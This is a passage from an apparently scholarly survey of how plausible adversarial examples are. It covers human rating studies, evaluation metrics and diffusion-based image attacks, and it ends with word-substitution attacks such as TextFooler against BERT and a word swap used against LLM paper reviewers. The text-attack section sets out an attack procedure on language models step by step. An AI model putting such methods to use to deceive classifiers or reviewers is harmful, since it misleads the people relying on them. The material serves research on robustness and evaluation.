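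The attack has a high transfer rate, but it visibly changes the images. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per pixel value, above the nominal limit of 16. Encoding and decoding a photograph without an attack already changes it by about 13 levels. Smoothing improved FID from 128 to 97 but reduced average success, including on ResNet-50 itself, from 98.2% to 89.9%. Eight participants judged 19% of the attack images to be unmodified, compared with 57% for DiffAttack and 91.5% for untouched photographs.

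## Do people find these inputs plausible, and can automatic metrics tell?

Eight people rated the images from *Latent Transfer Attack*, and 22 checked the labels of NatADiff's images. Tests this small can expose obvious faults, but they cannot show that an attack's images look as real as photographs. Other papers have no human test. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed the literature on unrestricted attacks and found that many papers either ignored image quality or relied only on automatic metrics.

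The attack in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE* (Xiang, Liu and Zheng, 2021) alters the fine detail of a photograph. The researchers call the changes imperceptible to human eyes, based on FID and LPIPS, each converted to a score out of 100. On one classifier, their images scored 99.7 for FID and 99.9 for LPIPS. PGD's images scored 99.0 and 99.7, although Xiang and colleagues describe the noise left by attacks of this type as perceptible, so a score of 99 evidently does not rule out visible changes.

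### The SCOOTER study

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to evaluate each attack with enough human raters to support a statistical conclusion. In their main study, 346 participants rated images from six attacks, with a separate group for each attack.

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv tries up to 1,000 shifts in the hue and saturation of the whole picture. cAdv recolours parts of the picture with a network trained to colour photographs. Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the picture into segments and gives each one colours that are realistic for its contents. The other three attacks, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. AdvPP samples images that fool the target model while staying close in meaning to the original.

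The target was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training against changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the target classified correctly. Fazlija and colleagues had removed pictures with more than one labelled object and pictures with watermarks, filters or other visible edits. Participants saw only attack images that had fooled the target. Each participant went through three stages:

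1. Pass a colour vision test with five images.
2. Read instructions on how to recognise edited images, then pick out the edited one in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues edited these practice images by hand, so that nobody learned to recognise a particular attack.
3. Rate 106 images one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). These were 50 unaltered photographs, 50 attack images and six attention checks, drawn at random, so participants did not compare an attack image with its original side by side.

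### Why equivalence has to be shown

An ordinary significance test assumes no difference between two groups, and a small or noisy study often fails to reject this assumption. Suppose a study finds that real photographs score 0.5 points higher than attack images, with a standard error of 0.4. The difference is not significant ($p\approx0.21$), but the data are compatible with a gap of more than one point. If a non-significant result counted as proof of plausibility, researchers could obtain that proof by recruiting very few people.

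An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two means differ by more than some margin, and requires the data to rule this out. With a margin of 0.2, there are two hypotheses to reject:

$$\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{modified}}<-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{modified}}>0.2 .$$

Rejecting both at the 5% level is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval for the difference lying entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. In the example, the interval runs from −0.16 to 1.16, so the attack fails the test. If a larger study found a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03, the interval would be 0.05 to 0.15, and the attack would pass. That gap would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, but it is too small to matter.

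Fazlija and colleagues chose the margin by simulation. For each colour attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and recalculated the mean rating of the unaltered photographs for each group. The mean moved by up to about 0.2 from its usual value, so the margin is roughly the largest fluctuation that the choice of participants would cause.

### All the attacks failed

The table gives the results, ordered by how real each attack's images looked. Fazlija and colleagues added GA-DMI-FSA later, with 50 new participants. It is a transfer attack, and its designers had won a 2021 contest with a related method.

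| Attack | Success rate against the target | Mean rating of attack images | Mean rating of real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| GA-DMI-FSA (added later) | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

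No attack came close to passing. The smallest gap was about five times the margin, and the average rating for every attack's images fell on the "modified" side of the scale.

The attacks left different artefacts. NCF often covered the whole picture in strong colours, cAdv left coloured patches, and SemAdv's changes were greyer and subtler. DiffAttack produced unnaturally smooth textures and damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed the background. ACA made practically a new picture, with the main object drawn abstractly and little detail behind it.

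The unaltered photographs always came from the same collection, but participants rated them lower when they were mixed with AdvPP or ACA images. Those participants also took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 to 19 for the other four main attacks. They were apparently less sure what to look for and became more suspicious of every image. The gap between the ratings of unaltered and attack images is therefore a fairer measure than the rating of the attack images alone. SemAdv's images were rated slightly more real than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap.

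Newer methods did not consistently get higher ratings. SemAdv dates from 2018 and is the simplest of the attacks, yet people rated its images above those of four of the five others in the main study.

### Success and plausibility

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how imperceptible its changes are. Their figures suggest otherwise. Suppose we order the six main attacks from least to most successful, and again from most to least real-looking. AdvPP, SemAdv and NCF hold the same place in both lists, ACA and DiffAttack move by one place, and cAdv moves by two. Spearman's rank correlation between success and rating, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is therefore

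$$\rho=-\left(1-\frac{6\,(1^2+1^2+2^2)}{6\,(6^2-1)}\right)\approx-0.83 .$$

Of the 720 possible orderings of six attacks, 42 would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so $p=0.058$. By the reasoning behind the equivalence test, a result just short of significance is not evidence that there is no correlation. Including GA-DMI-FSA as a seventh attack gives a correlation of −0.89 ($p=0.012$). Using the gap instead of the rating weakens the correlation to −0.71 for six attacks and −0.82 for seven.

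These data points make it unlikely that more successful attacks also look more real, but there are too few of them to show how strong the opposite tendency is. The attacks are not a random sample, and Fazlija and colleagues ran each at only one setting. The ratings also cover only images that fooled the model. The rated AdvPP images come from about 240 of the 2,966 photographs, probably those where a small change was enough, while the NCF images come from nearly all of them.

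### Objections to the test

Fazlija and colleagues told participants what to look for. They advertised the study as "How good are you at detecting modified images?", listed odd colours, noise and sharp edges as signs of editing, and offered a leaderboard for correct answers. About half of the images were edited. Someone scrolling through pictures or moderating a busy website would be much less alert, so the results show that the edited images fail careful inspection, but not that people would notice them in everyday use.

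General suspicion cannot explain the gap, though, because the same people rated the real photographs under the same instructions. Suspicion did affect those ratings, which averaged at most 1.03 on a scale with a maximum of 2.

A more serious problem is that an edited picture can still be plausible. Participants were told to mark greyscale or filtered photographs as modified, but people often post such photographs online. A greyish SemAdv image could score −2 in this study and still look ordinary on a social network. Participants also did not say what each picture showed, so the study did not test label preservation, which matters most for ACA's loose redrawings.

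The attacks may also have looked worse because the target model was trained to resist small changes, which forces an attacker to make larger ones. Fazlija and colleagues defend this choice of target as realistic and more demanding, but they note that NCF's and cAdv's changes were more obvious than in the papers that introduced those attacks. They suggest that the robust target and a favourable choice of examples in those papers could each explain the difference.

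To check whether their findings depended on the target, they tested the same images on four ordinary classifiers. Within each attack, the number of these classifiers an image fooled had little relation to how real it looked, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. But all of these images had been made to fool the robust model, and a new attack on an ordinary classifier could stop earlier, with smaller changes. In the small *Latent Transfer Attack* test, DiffAttack images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fared better than would be expected from a mean rating of −1.39, though still much worse than untouched photographs.

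### Can automatic metrics replace people?

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, while automatic image-quality metrics cost almost nothing. These metrics fall into two groups. Distribution distances, such as FID, compare a set of attack images with a set of real ones. Full-reference metrics compare each attack image with its original. They include LPIPS, SSIM (which compares local brightness, contrast and structure) and TOPIQ (a neural network trained to judge image quality).

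Fazlija and colleagues calculated several of these metrics for the six main attacks. For the distribution distances, they extracted features with a newer network than the one FID uses. They also had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rate the images on the same scale as the participants. The bottom row of the table gives the rank correlation between each column's ranking of the attacks and the participants' ranking.

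| Attack | People's mean rating | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | GPT-4o's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 0.50 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | −0.91 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | −0.63 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | −1.51 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | −1.41 |
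| NCF | −1.69 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | −1.50 |
| Agreement with people | | −1.00 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, ranked the attacks in exactly the reverse of people's order. It rated NCF's images, which people found the least convincing, as by far the closest to real photographs. This may be partly because the distance tends to be higher for small sets of images, and the sets ranged from about 240 images for AdvPP to 2,735 for NCF. NCF's set also contains altered versions of 92% of the original photographs, so the two sets show nearly the same scenes. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the formula gives better scores to less realistic images, but it shows that comparing FID scores can be misleading when attacks succeed at different rates.

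Two other distribution distances did not reverse people's ranking of the attacks. The kernel distance agreed with people slightly better than TOPIQ did, and the sliced Wasserstein distance also agreed weakly. These differences don't mean much with only six attacks.

For single images, Fazlija and colleagues correlated the scores from 15 full-reference metrics, including LPIPS and SSIM, with each image's average human rating. No metric did well across all six attacks. TOPIQ did best on four of them. Its correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but no higher than 0.14 for ACA, NCF and AdvPP, and slightly negative for cAdv.

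Noise in the human ratings explains some of this. Each DiffAttack, ACA and NCF image received only about two ratings, and no metric could precisely predict an average of so few. Noise does not explain the result for AdvPP, whose images received about ten ratings each. TOPIQ's correlation on AdvPP was only 0.10, so it was of little use on the attack in the main study that people found hardest to detect.

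*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest in which about a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool standard classifiers. In the first two stages, the organisers multiplied each team's success rate by scores based on FID and LPIPS. In the final, five human raters instead compared each successful image with its original, voted on whether the meaning had changed, and graded the image's quality from 1 to 5.

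The ranking changed considerably in the final. Of the top five teams, the one with the highest first-stage score came fourth. GoodAdv came second despite having the lowest success rate of the five in both automatic stages. Chen and colleagues credit the visual quality of its images, but the winning team reports an average quality score of 2.85 for its own images and 2.3 for the runner-up's. If the 2.3 is GoodAdv's, its final score implies that it fooled the classifier about 92% of the time, so a high success rate may have helped it more than quality did. The final also used new photographs, so it is harder to attribute the changes in rank to the human judges.

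### A vision-language model as the judge

GPT-4o agreed with people more closely than any of the metrics did. Fazlija and colleagues gave it a version of the participants' instructions and showed it one image per request, which cost about $5 for a full set of 2,966 images. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively. It rated between 89% and 95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack negatively, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

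On average, GPT-4o considered AdvPP's images more likely real than modified, whereas people considered them more likely modified. Fazlija and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o only as a first screen, which seems right. If it judges an attack's images to be modified, researchers can skip the human study, but a judgment that they are real is weak evidence, because the model failed on the attack where people were also least certain. Much more capable models have appeared since 2024, so the 29% result applies to GPT-4o and doesn't establish a limit on what vision-language models can detect.

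### Judges who settle only the label

In the bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018, human judges would decide only what a picture showed, not whether somebody had edited it. The rules required a unanimous verdict from at least three judges. Each would have to answer, for example, "definitely yes" for a bird and "definitely no" for a bicycle, and be confident that no other judge would disagree.

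The bird also had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. Toys, paintings and sculptures were not allowed, but photorealistic computer graphics were. These rules tested label preservation very strictly but hardly tested realism, so an attacker could submit an obviously artificial scene as long as the bird in it was unmistakable.

Judging had to be strict because a single image could decide a large prize. A defending model could decline to answer when unsure, as long as it classified at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. One confident mistake on a valid image would defeat it, and the first model to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Defenders who found an image ambiguous could appeal to a review board.

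The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks, and according to their project page, the full contest would start once defenders had conclusively solved it. As of April 2020, according to a copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, one team claimed to have solved the warm-up, and the organisers were checking this while preparing the full contest. The proposal therefore provides a careful procedure for judging labels, but no results on how often attackers could satisfy it.

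### Perturbations that mislead people

Using people as judges assumes that the attack does not affect them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 participants. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs images as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The changes were visible, at 32 out of 255 brightness levels. Participants saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

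A perturbation could cause errors simply by making the picture harder to see. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of noise the same but almost eliminated the effect on networks. Most participants were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

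In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed so that networks labelled it "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more than half the time in all three groups of pictures.

These count as errors only because Elsayed and colleagues treated the original photograph's label as correct. If the correct label were whatever the participants answered, no image could fool them. With unlimited time, people generally still gave the original label, so the careful person in the definition of an adversarial example remained a reliable judge.

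Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*) argued that people can anticipate which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*) replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They attributed much of it to participants making educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, when they had only a few labels to choose from. After they controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

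In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much smaller changes and no time limit. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, each altered to make networks favour a different wrong label. They had to choose which version looked more like one of those labels, such as a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so recognising it could not guide the choice.

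When the images were changed by only 2 brightness levels, 52% of participants' choices matched the attack's prediction, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network not used to make the images matched the prediction 85.3% of the time. The human effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. Participants also chose differently from the same pair of images when Veerabadran and colleagues asked about the other label, so they were not simply picking the clearer or less distorted picture.

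This bias is too weak to change the outcome of an ordinary vote on labels. When participants in the same project classified single images, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. But with changes of 32 levels and unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the flipped control, possibly because the perturbation covered details that distinguish the two animals.

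## Does a more plausible input make a weaker attack?

Among the six attacks in the main SCOOTER study, the more successful ones tended to produce less convincing images (rank correlation −0.83). But this correlation compares different attacks, each at a single setting, so it doesn't show how the success of any one attack changes when the attacker requires more plausible inputs.

Part of the answer is a matter of logic. Let $S$ be all the inputs that an attacker could submit, $P$ the plausible ones among them, and $\mathcal L$ the target model's loss. Then

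$$\max_{x\in P}\mathcal L(x)\ \le\ \max_{x\in S}\mathcal L(x),$$

because every input in $P$ is also in $S$. An attacker who knows the target and can search perfectly never gains from a plausibility requirement, though it may cost nothing if some plausible input also fools the model.

Requiring plausible inputs can help real attackers, who search imperfectly and often work on a substitute model. AdvGAN fooled digit classifiers more often when trained with a discriminator than without one. Biggio and colleagues favoured realistic PDF files because they could estimate the detector's score more reliably for those files.

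### Three goals at once

*Plausible Counterfactuals* (Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser, 2020) treated plausibility, size of change and effect on the target model as three separate goals. The aim was to explain a classifier, not attack it. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for a model to give another answer. For example, a bank's model might have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been £3,000 higher.

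An adversarial example can serve as a counterfactual explanation, because it shows a change to the input that alters the model's answer. But many counterfactuals are not adversarial examples. For example, a higher income is a good reason to approve a loan, so the model makes no error when it changes its answer from rejection to approval.

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser studied a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as male or female. They used AttGAN, a GAN that redraws a face according to a list of attributes. The list $a$ had 13 entries, including hair colour, glasses and age. Given a photograph $x$ and a change $\delta$ to its attributes, the generator draws a new face $x'$ with attributes $a+\delta$. The search tries to minimise three quantities:

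$$f_{\text{gan}}=D(x)-D(x'),\qquad f_{\text{adv}}=-\,\ell(T(x'),y),\qquad f_{\text{att}}=\|\delta\|_2 .$$

$D$ is the discriminator's realism score for the new face, so $f_{\text{gan}}$ falls as that score rises. $T$ is the target model and $\ell$ is its loss for the original label $y$, so $f_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the model's prediction moves away from that label. The third quantity is the size of the change to the attributes, not to the pixels.

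Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, extended the method to six tasks, each with a different generator. They used an evolutionary search:

1. Start with 100 random changes $\delta$.
2. Combine and mutate them to produce 100 new ones.
3. Generate an image from each new change and calculate its three scores.
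4. Rank old and new changes together, keep the best 100, and return to step 2.

After 50 rounds, the search has tested about 5,000 images. It needs only the target's outputs, so it also works for a black-box attacker.

### Pareto dominance

Ranking candidates on three scores requires a rule for comparing them. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Here are four invented candidates, for which lower scores are better:

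| Candidate | Implausibility | Failure to fool the model | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

B beats C on all three scores, so nobody has a reason to choose C. A, B and D form the Pareto front. A is the most plausible but the least likely to fool the model, while D is the most likely to fool it but looks wrong. B needs the largest change of the three.

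Most attacks instead add their goals together with fixed weights, as RiskyDiff does with its conformity score. With equal weights, A and B would tie at 0.90, ahead of D at 1.05. If failure to fool the model counted three times as much, D would come first at 1.15, ahead of B at 1.30. Each choice of weights gives only one answer, whereas the front shows how much plausibility the attacker must give up for a stronger effect.

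### Six experiments

Del Ser and colleagues started each experiment from one image and looked at what the edits on the Pareto front had changed.

| Original and other class | Main changes | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Man's shoe, other footwear | Colour, with the shape intact | The classifier depended heavily on colour |
| Man's face, woman's face | Blonde hair, glasses, smile | These features occurred together mostly in photographs of women |
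| Fiddler crab, pyjamas | Colours typical of pyjamas | The two classes have no shapes in common |
| 3D model of a chair, Xbox | A denser middle section | The classifier looked mainly at the chair's rectangular back |
| Cathedral, office | A bleached background | No cathedral in the training data had a fully overcast sky |
| Handwritten 4, other digits | Missing parts of strokes | The training data contained few incomplete digits |

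The face experiment shows the conflict between the goals most clearly. Large edits always affected the classifier substantially. Small edits varied in their effect, but those with a strong effect were generally implausible. Long blonde hair pushed the classifier most strongly towards "female", while the more plausible edits tended to include glasses or a smile.

These edits exposed a bias in the training data. Glasses were more common on men, but most of the faces with glasses, blonde hair and a smile belonged to women. The classifier had apparently learned to associate that combination with women.

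Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser had already tested the role of hair colour by retraining their classifier on data without blonde women. Its confidence that an edited man was male then fell sharply even when his hair was not blonde. The search now relied more on changing a woman's fringe and apparent age to get her classified as male. Hair colour still seemed to matter, but less than before. They illustrated this with only one man and one woman, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

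In the crab experiment, the search found no image that was both clearly plausible and strongly adversarial. The most plausible images kept recognisable parts of the crab, such as its legs. Some of the implausible ones had the right colours for pyjamas but no recognisable shape.

Each experiment used one randomly chosen image, which is too few to establish how steep the trade-off usually is. Apart from the ImageNet model, the classifiers were also small networks, developed with 300 to 9,000 examples. A better-trained classifier might have depended less on hair or sky.

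Using a discriminator in place of human judges is a further weakness. Del Ser and colleagues repeated the digit experiment after adding digits with erased parts to the training data. The resulting images were plausible by the standard of the new data but did not look like digits. A discriminator measures resemblance to its training data, which may include things that people would reject. It also can't determine an image's true label. If an edit makes a man's face look like a woman's to people as well, the classifier's new label may be correct.

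### Why plausible errors exist at all

If a classifier were perfect on realistic images, an attacker could fool it only with unrealistic ones. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that plausible adversarial examples are the mistakes a classifier makes on ordinary data.

Their argument uses the idea of a data manifold. A 28 × 28 image contains 784 numbers, but handwritten letters vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, size and thickness of stroke. The images that could really occur therefore form a thin surface, the manifold, within the space of all possible images. An on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde x$ lies on this surface and satisfies

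$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every } y'\neq y .$$

The model $f$ gives a wrong answer even though the original label $y$ is still the most likely one under the true data distribution.

Stutz and colleagues tested whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold by building a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, stretched, scaled and rotated. They ran PGD on a classifier and searched for the genuine letter nearest to each adversarial example. The nearest letter was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly straight off the manifold.

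They then confined the attack to the manifold by changing the latent vector $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta .$$

The decoder, $\mathrm{dec}$, turns the changed latent vector into an image. For real data, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class, so that an altered 8 would remain an 8. This attack produced meaningful changes, such as removing a pullover's collar, but adversarial examples were significantly harder to find than with PGD.

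On-manifold examples can occur in ordinary data, so a classifier's errors on them should be the same kind of error that an ordinary test measures, and more training data should reduce both. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images and found that the success rate of on-manifold attacks and the test error both fell as the number of images grew. The success rate of ordinary PGD hardly changed, except on adversarially trained models.

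Even an accurate classifier misclassifies some plausible images. If it gets 99% of genuine images right, an attacker who generates 1,000 equally realistic images at random can expect about ten mistakes. A search can find such mistakes more efficiently. As the classifier improves, fewer mistakes remain, so plausible attacks should become harder to find. The small pilot by Zhao and colleagues fits this prediction, since the images that fooled the more accurate of their two digit classifiers were less convincing.

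The evidence is weaker for data whose manifold is hard to model. On small clothing images, the link between test error and on-manifold attacks was less clear, and on celebrity faces, most of the generated examples were not very realistic. Stutz and colleagues also relied on the class-specific generators to preserve the true labels.

An image can also leave the manifold without looking wrong. The background of a digit in their data is perfectly uniform, so changing one background pixel by a single brightness level takes the image off the manifold, though nobody would notice the change. A norm-bounded attack can therefore be off the manifold, highly successful and still plausible to people.

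### How large a change the attacker needs

For an undefended model, the necessary change may be too small to involve any real trade-off. Take the earlier linear example, in which a photograph has 150,528 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a score of 0.5 for "panda". The change per input that brings the score to zero is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{0.5}{0.001\times150{,}528}\approx0.0033,$$

or about 0.85 brightness levels out of 255. Since an image file stores whole levels, a change of one level is enough. A more robust model with the same score but weights a tenth as large would require about 8.5 levels, slightly more than the typical limit of 8.

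A larger budget gives the attacker more options but also makes it easier to change the true label. For example, when Tramèr and colleagues' program altered digits under a larger budget, people relabeled more of the images. Evaluators who assume the label stays the same may therefore report higher success at a larger budget partly because they count more of the model's correct answers as errors.

### How strongly to guide a diffusion model

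Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, measured the effect of guidance strength directly, with ResNet-50 as the target model. They generated 1,300 images at each setting with their own version of AdvDiff, which guides sampling with the target model's gradient, and compared it with a modified form of guidance.

| Guidance strength | AdvDiff success | AdvDiff FID | DPAC success | DPAC FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
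| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.4 | 50.1% | 35.7 |
| 1 | 100.0% | 35.0 | 97.9% | 34.6 |
| 2 | 100.0% | 34.7 | 100.0% | 33.9 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 39.9 | 99.9% | 35.1 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 69.4 | 99.6% | 44.9 |

AdvDiff succeeded every time at a guidance strength of 1, and FID did not rise until the strength was above 2. Lee and colleagues describe image quality collapsing as the attacker increases guidance to gain success, but that collapse came at a strength of 10, far more than the attack required. The Inception Score did fall from the start, from 33.3 at the weakest setting to 30.7 at a strength of 2, so image quality may have dropped slightly before FID rose.

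DPAC reduces the damage by removing part of the attack's gradient. Let $w$ be this gradient and $s$ the diffusion model's score, which points towards more probable images. The method uses only

$$u=w-\frac{\langle w,s\rangle}{\langle s,s\rangle}\,s .$$

For an image with two pixels, suppose $w=(3,4)$ and $s=(0,2)$. Then $w\cdot s=8$ and $s\cdot s=4$, so $u=(3,4)-\frac{8}{4}\,(0,2)=(3,0)$. The attack changes only the first pixel, and a small step in that direction leaves the probability of the image about the same. The method rescales $u$ to the chosen strength before applying it.

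The modification helped most under excessive guidance, where it reduced FID from 69.4 to 44.9. At similar success rates of 97% to 98%, it improved FID by less than one point, a small difference for 1,300 images. At the weakest setting, it roughly halved the success rate.

The task was also fairly easy because the wrong label was always the next one in ImageNet's list, which is often a similar animal, such as a tiger shark for a great white shark. Collins and colleagues tested NatADiff with random wrong labels, which are harder to reach, and found a clearer trade-off. The table shows how often ResNet-50, whose gradient guided the attack, and eight other models misclassified the images.

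| Guidance strength | ResNet-50 wrong | Other eight models wrong, on average | FID to ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 33.0% | 233.5 |
| 50 | 62% | 39.8% | 242.4 |
| 100 | 86% | 47.3% | 266.5 |
| 200 | 96% | 63.3% | 319.0 |

Each row is based on only 50 images, which greatly inflates FID, so these values are comparable only with one another. Each further gain in success seems to raise FID more as success approaches 100%. On ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of success added about 0.4 to FID between strengths of 20 and 50, and about 5.3 between 100 and 200.

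FID compares whole sets of images, so it does not show how guidance changed any one of them. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by generating every image twice from the same noise, once with guidance and once without. Because the sampler adds no further randomness, any difference within a pair comes from the guidance. Their images represent the distances measured by a self-driving car's laser scanner, and the target model labels each pixel as road, car or another class. They found that they could control the target model's loss of accuracy by adjusting the strength of the guidance.

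### Better generators and better searches

A stronger attack does not always need to look less realistic, because a better generator can make the inputs more realistic before the attack begins. When Poursaeed and colleagues' StyleGAN images failed to pass as real, the usual cause was the generator, not the attack.

A better search can also find effective images that the generator could already produce. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tests six ways of searching a diffusion model's latent vector by querying the target. Its target-search guidance also uses queries to search the condition, the input that controls what the diffusion model draws. This reduced the target's average accuracy by a further amount of between 5.9% and 24.6%, while FID rose by no more than 0.7. A second form of guidance raised FID by between 2.1 and 9.3.

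Some of that gain came from the extra queries. When the unguided searches had a similar total number of queries, target-search guidance still did better with three of the six methods. The largest difference was for SimBA, a simple random search, which left accuracy at 70.8% without guidance and 55.0% with it. The other three methods benefited more from using the extra queries on the latent vector.

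### Stronger targets and transfer

An attacker may have to give up more realism to fool a more capable classifier. At a guidance strength of 100, Collins and colleagues' attack fooled ResNet-50 86% of the time but ViT-H, a much larger classifier, only 52% of the time. Reaching 86% on ViT-H required a strength of 200, and the resulting images had an FID of 281.3, compared with 266.5 for the ResNet-50 images. The difference in FID is only a rough indication because each setting had just 50 images.

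Improving transfer can also make the images less like ordinary photographs. In a larger comparison on ResNet-50, NatADiff's averaging over altered copies of each image raised the average error rate of the eight other models from 42.4% to 51.8%, but worsened FID to ordinary photographs from 56.7 to 66.5. Success on ResNet-50 itself fell slightly, from 98.7% to 96.9%. An attacker with direct access to the target would therefore have done better on both success and FID without the averaging.

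However, FID measured against the difficult real photographs in ImageNet-A improved from 81.7 to 77.3. Whether the averaging made the images less realistic therefore depends on which real photographs they are compared with.

### The choice of wrong answer

An attacker can often avoid much of the trade-off by choosing a wrong label that is easier to reach. When Collins and colleagues attacked ViT-H, targeting the wrong label closest in meaning to the true one, instead of a random one, improved FID from 88.0 to 53.9 and raised the success rate from 98.5% to 99.6%. The crab-to-pyjama search had a harder target because its two classes have almost nothing in common.

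Collins and colleagues acknowledge that confusing similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, may seem less serious. The usefulness of an easier mistake depends on the attacker's purpose. For example, making a classifier confuse two dog breeds does not help someone who wants a car to ignore a stop sign.

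## What makes an attack plausible in text, tables, software and network traffic?

A photograph is still valid after an attacker changes one pixel by one brightness level, but changing one byte of a program can make an instruction invalid and stop the program from running. In text, changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, a word-swapping attack in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of language models that review scientific papers, changed "implicit relation discovery" in a paper to "explicit relation discovery".

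The number or size of the changes is therefore a poor guide to plausibility outside images. Gradients are also less useful. Shifting a word's numerical representation along the gradient may raise the loss, but there may be no suitable word in that direction.

### Swapping words

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with near-synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. It needs only the classifier's scores:

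1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, ignoring words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 replacements with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Their cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical directions, must be above 0.7.
3. Discard any replacement that is a different part of speech or that changes the overall meaning too much, as measured by a separate network.
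4. If a remaining replacement changes the classifier's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the correct label's score most, and move to the next word.

The attack changed 6.1% of the words in IMDB film reviews and reduced the accuracy of Google's language model BERT from 90.9% to 13.6%. In a small test on short film reviews, human judges gave 92% of the altered sentences the same label as the originals. They rated the similarity between the altered and original sentences at 0.91 out of 1 on average.

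Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. In one case, TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They argued that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. When they asked people directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that they had set. A grammar checker also found more errors in half of the altered texts than in their originals.

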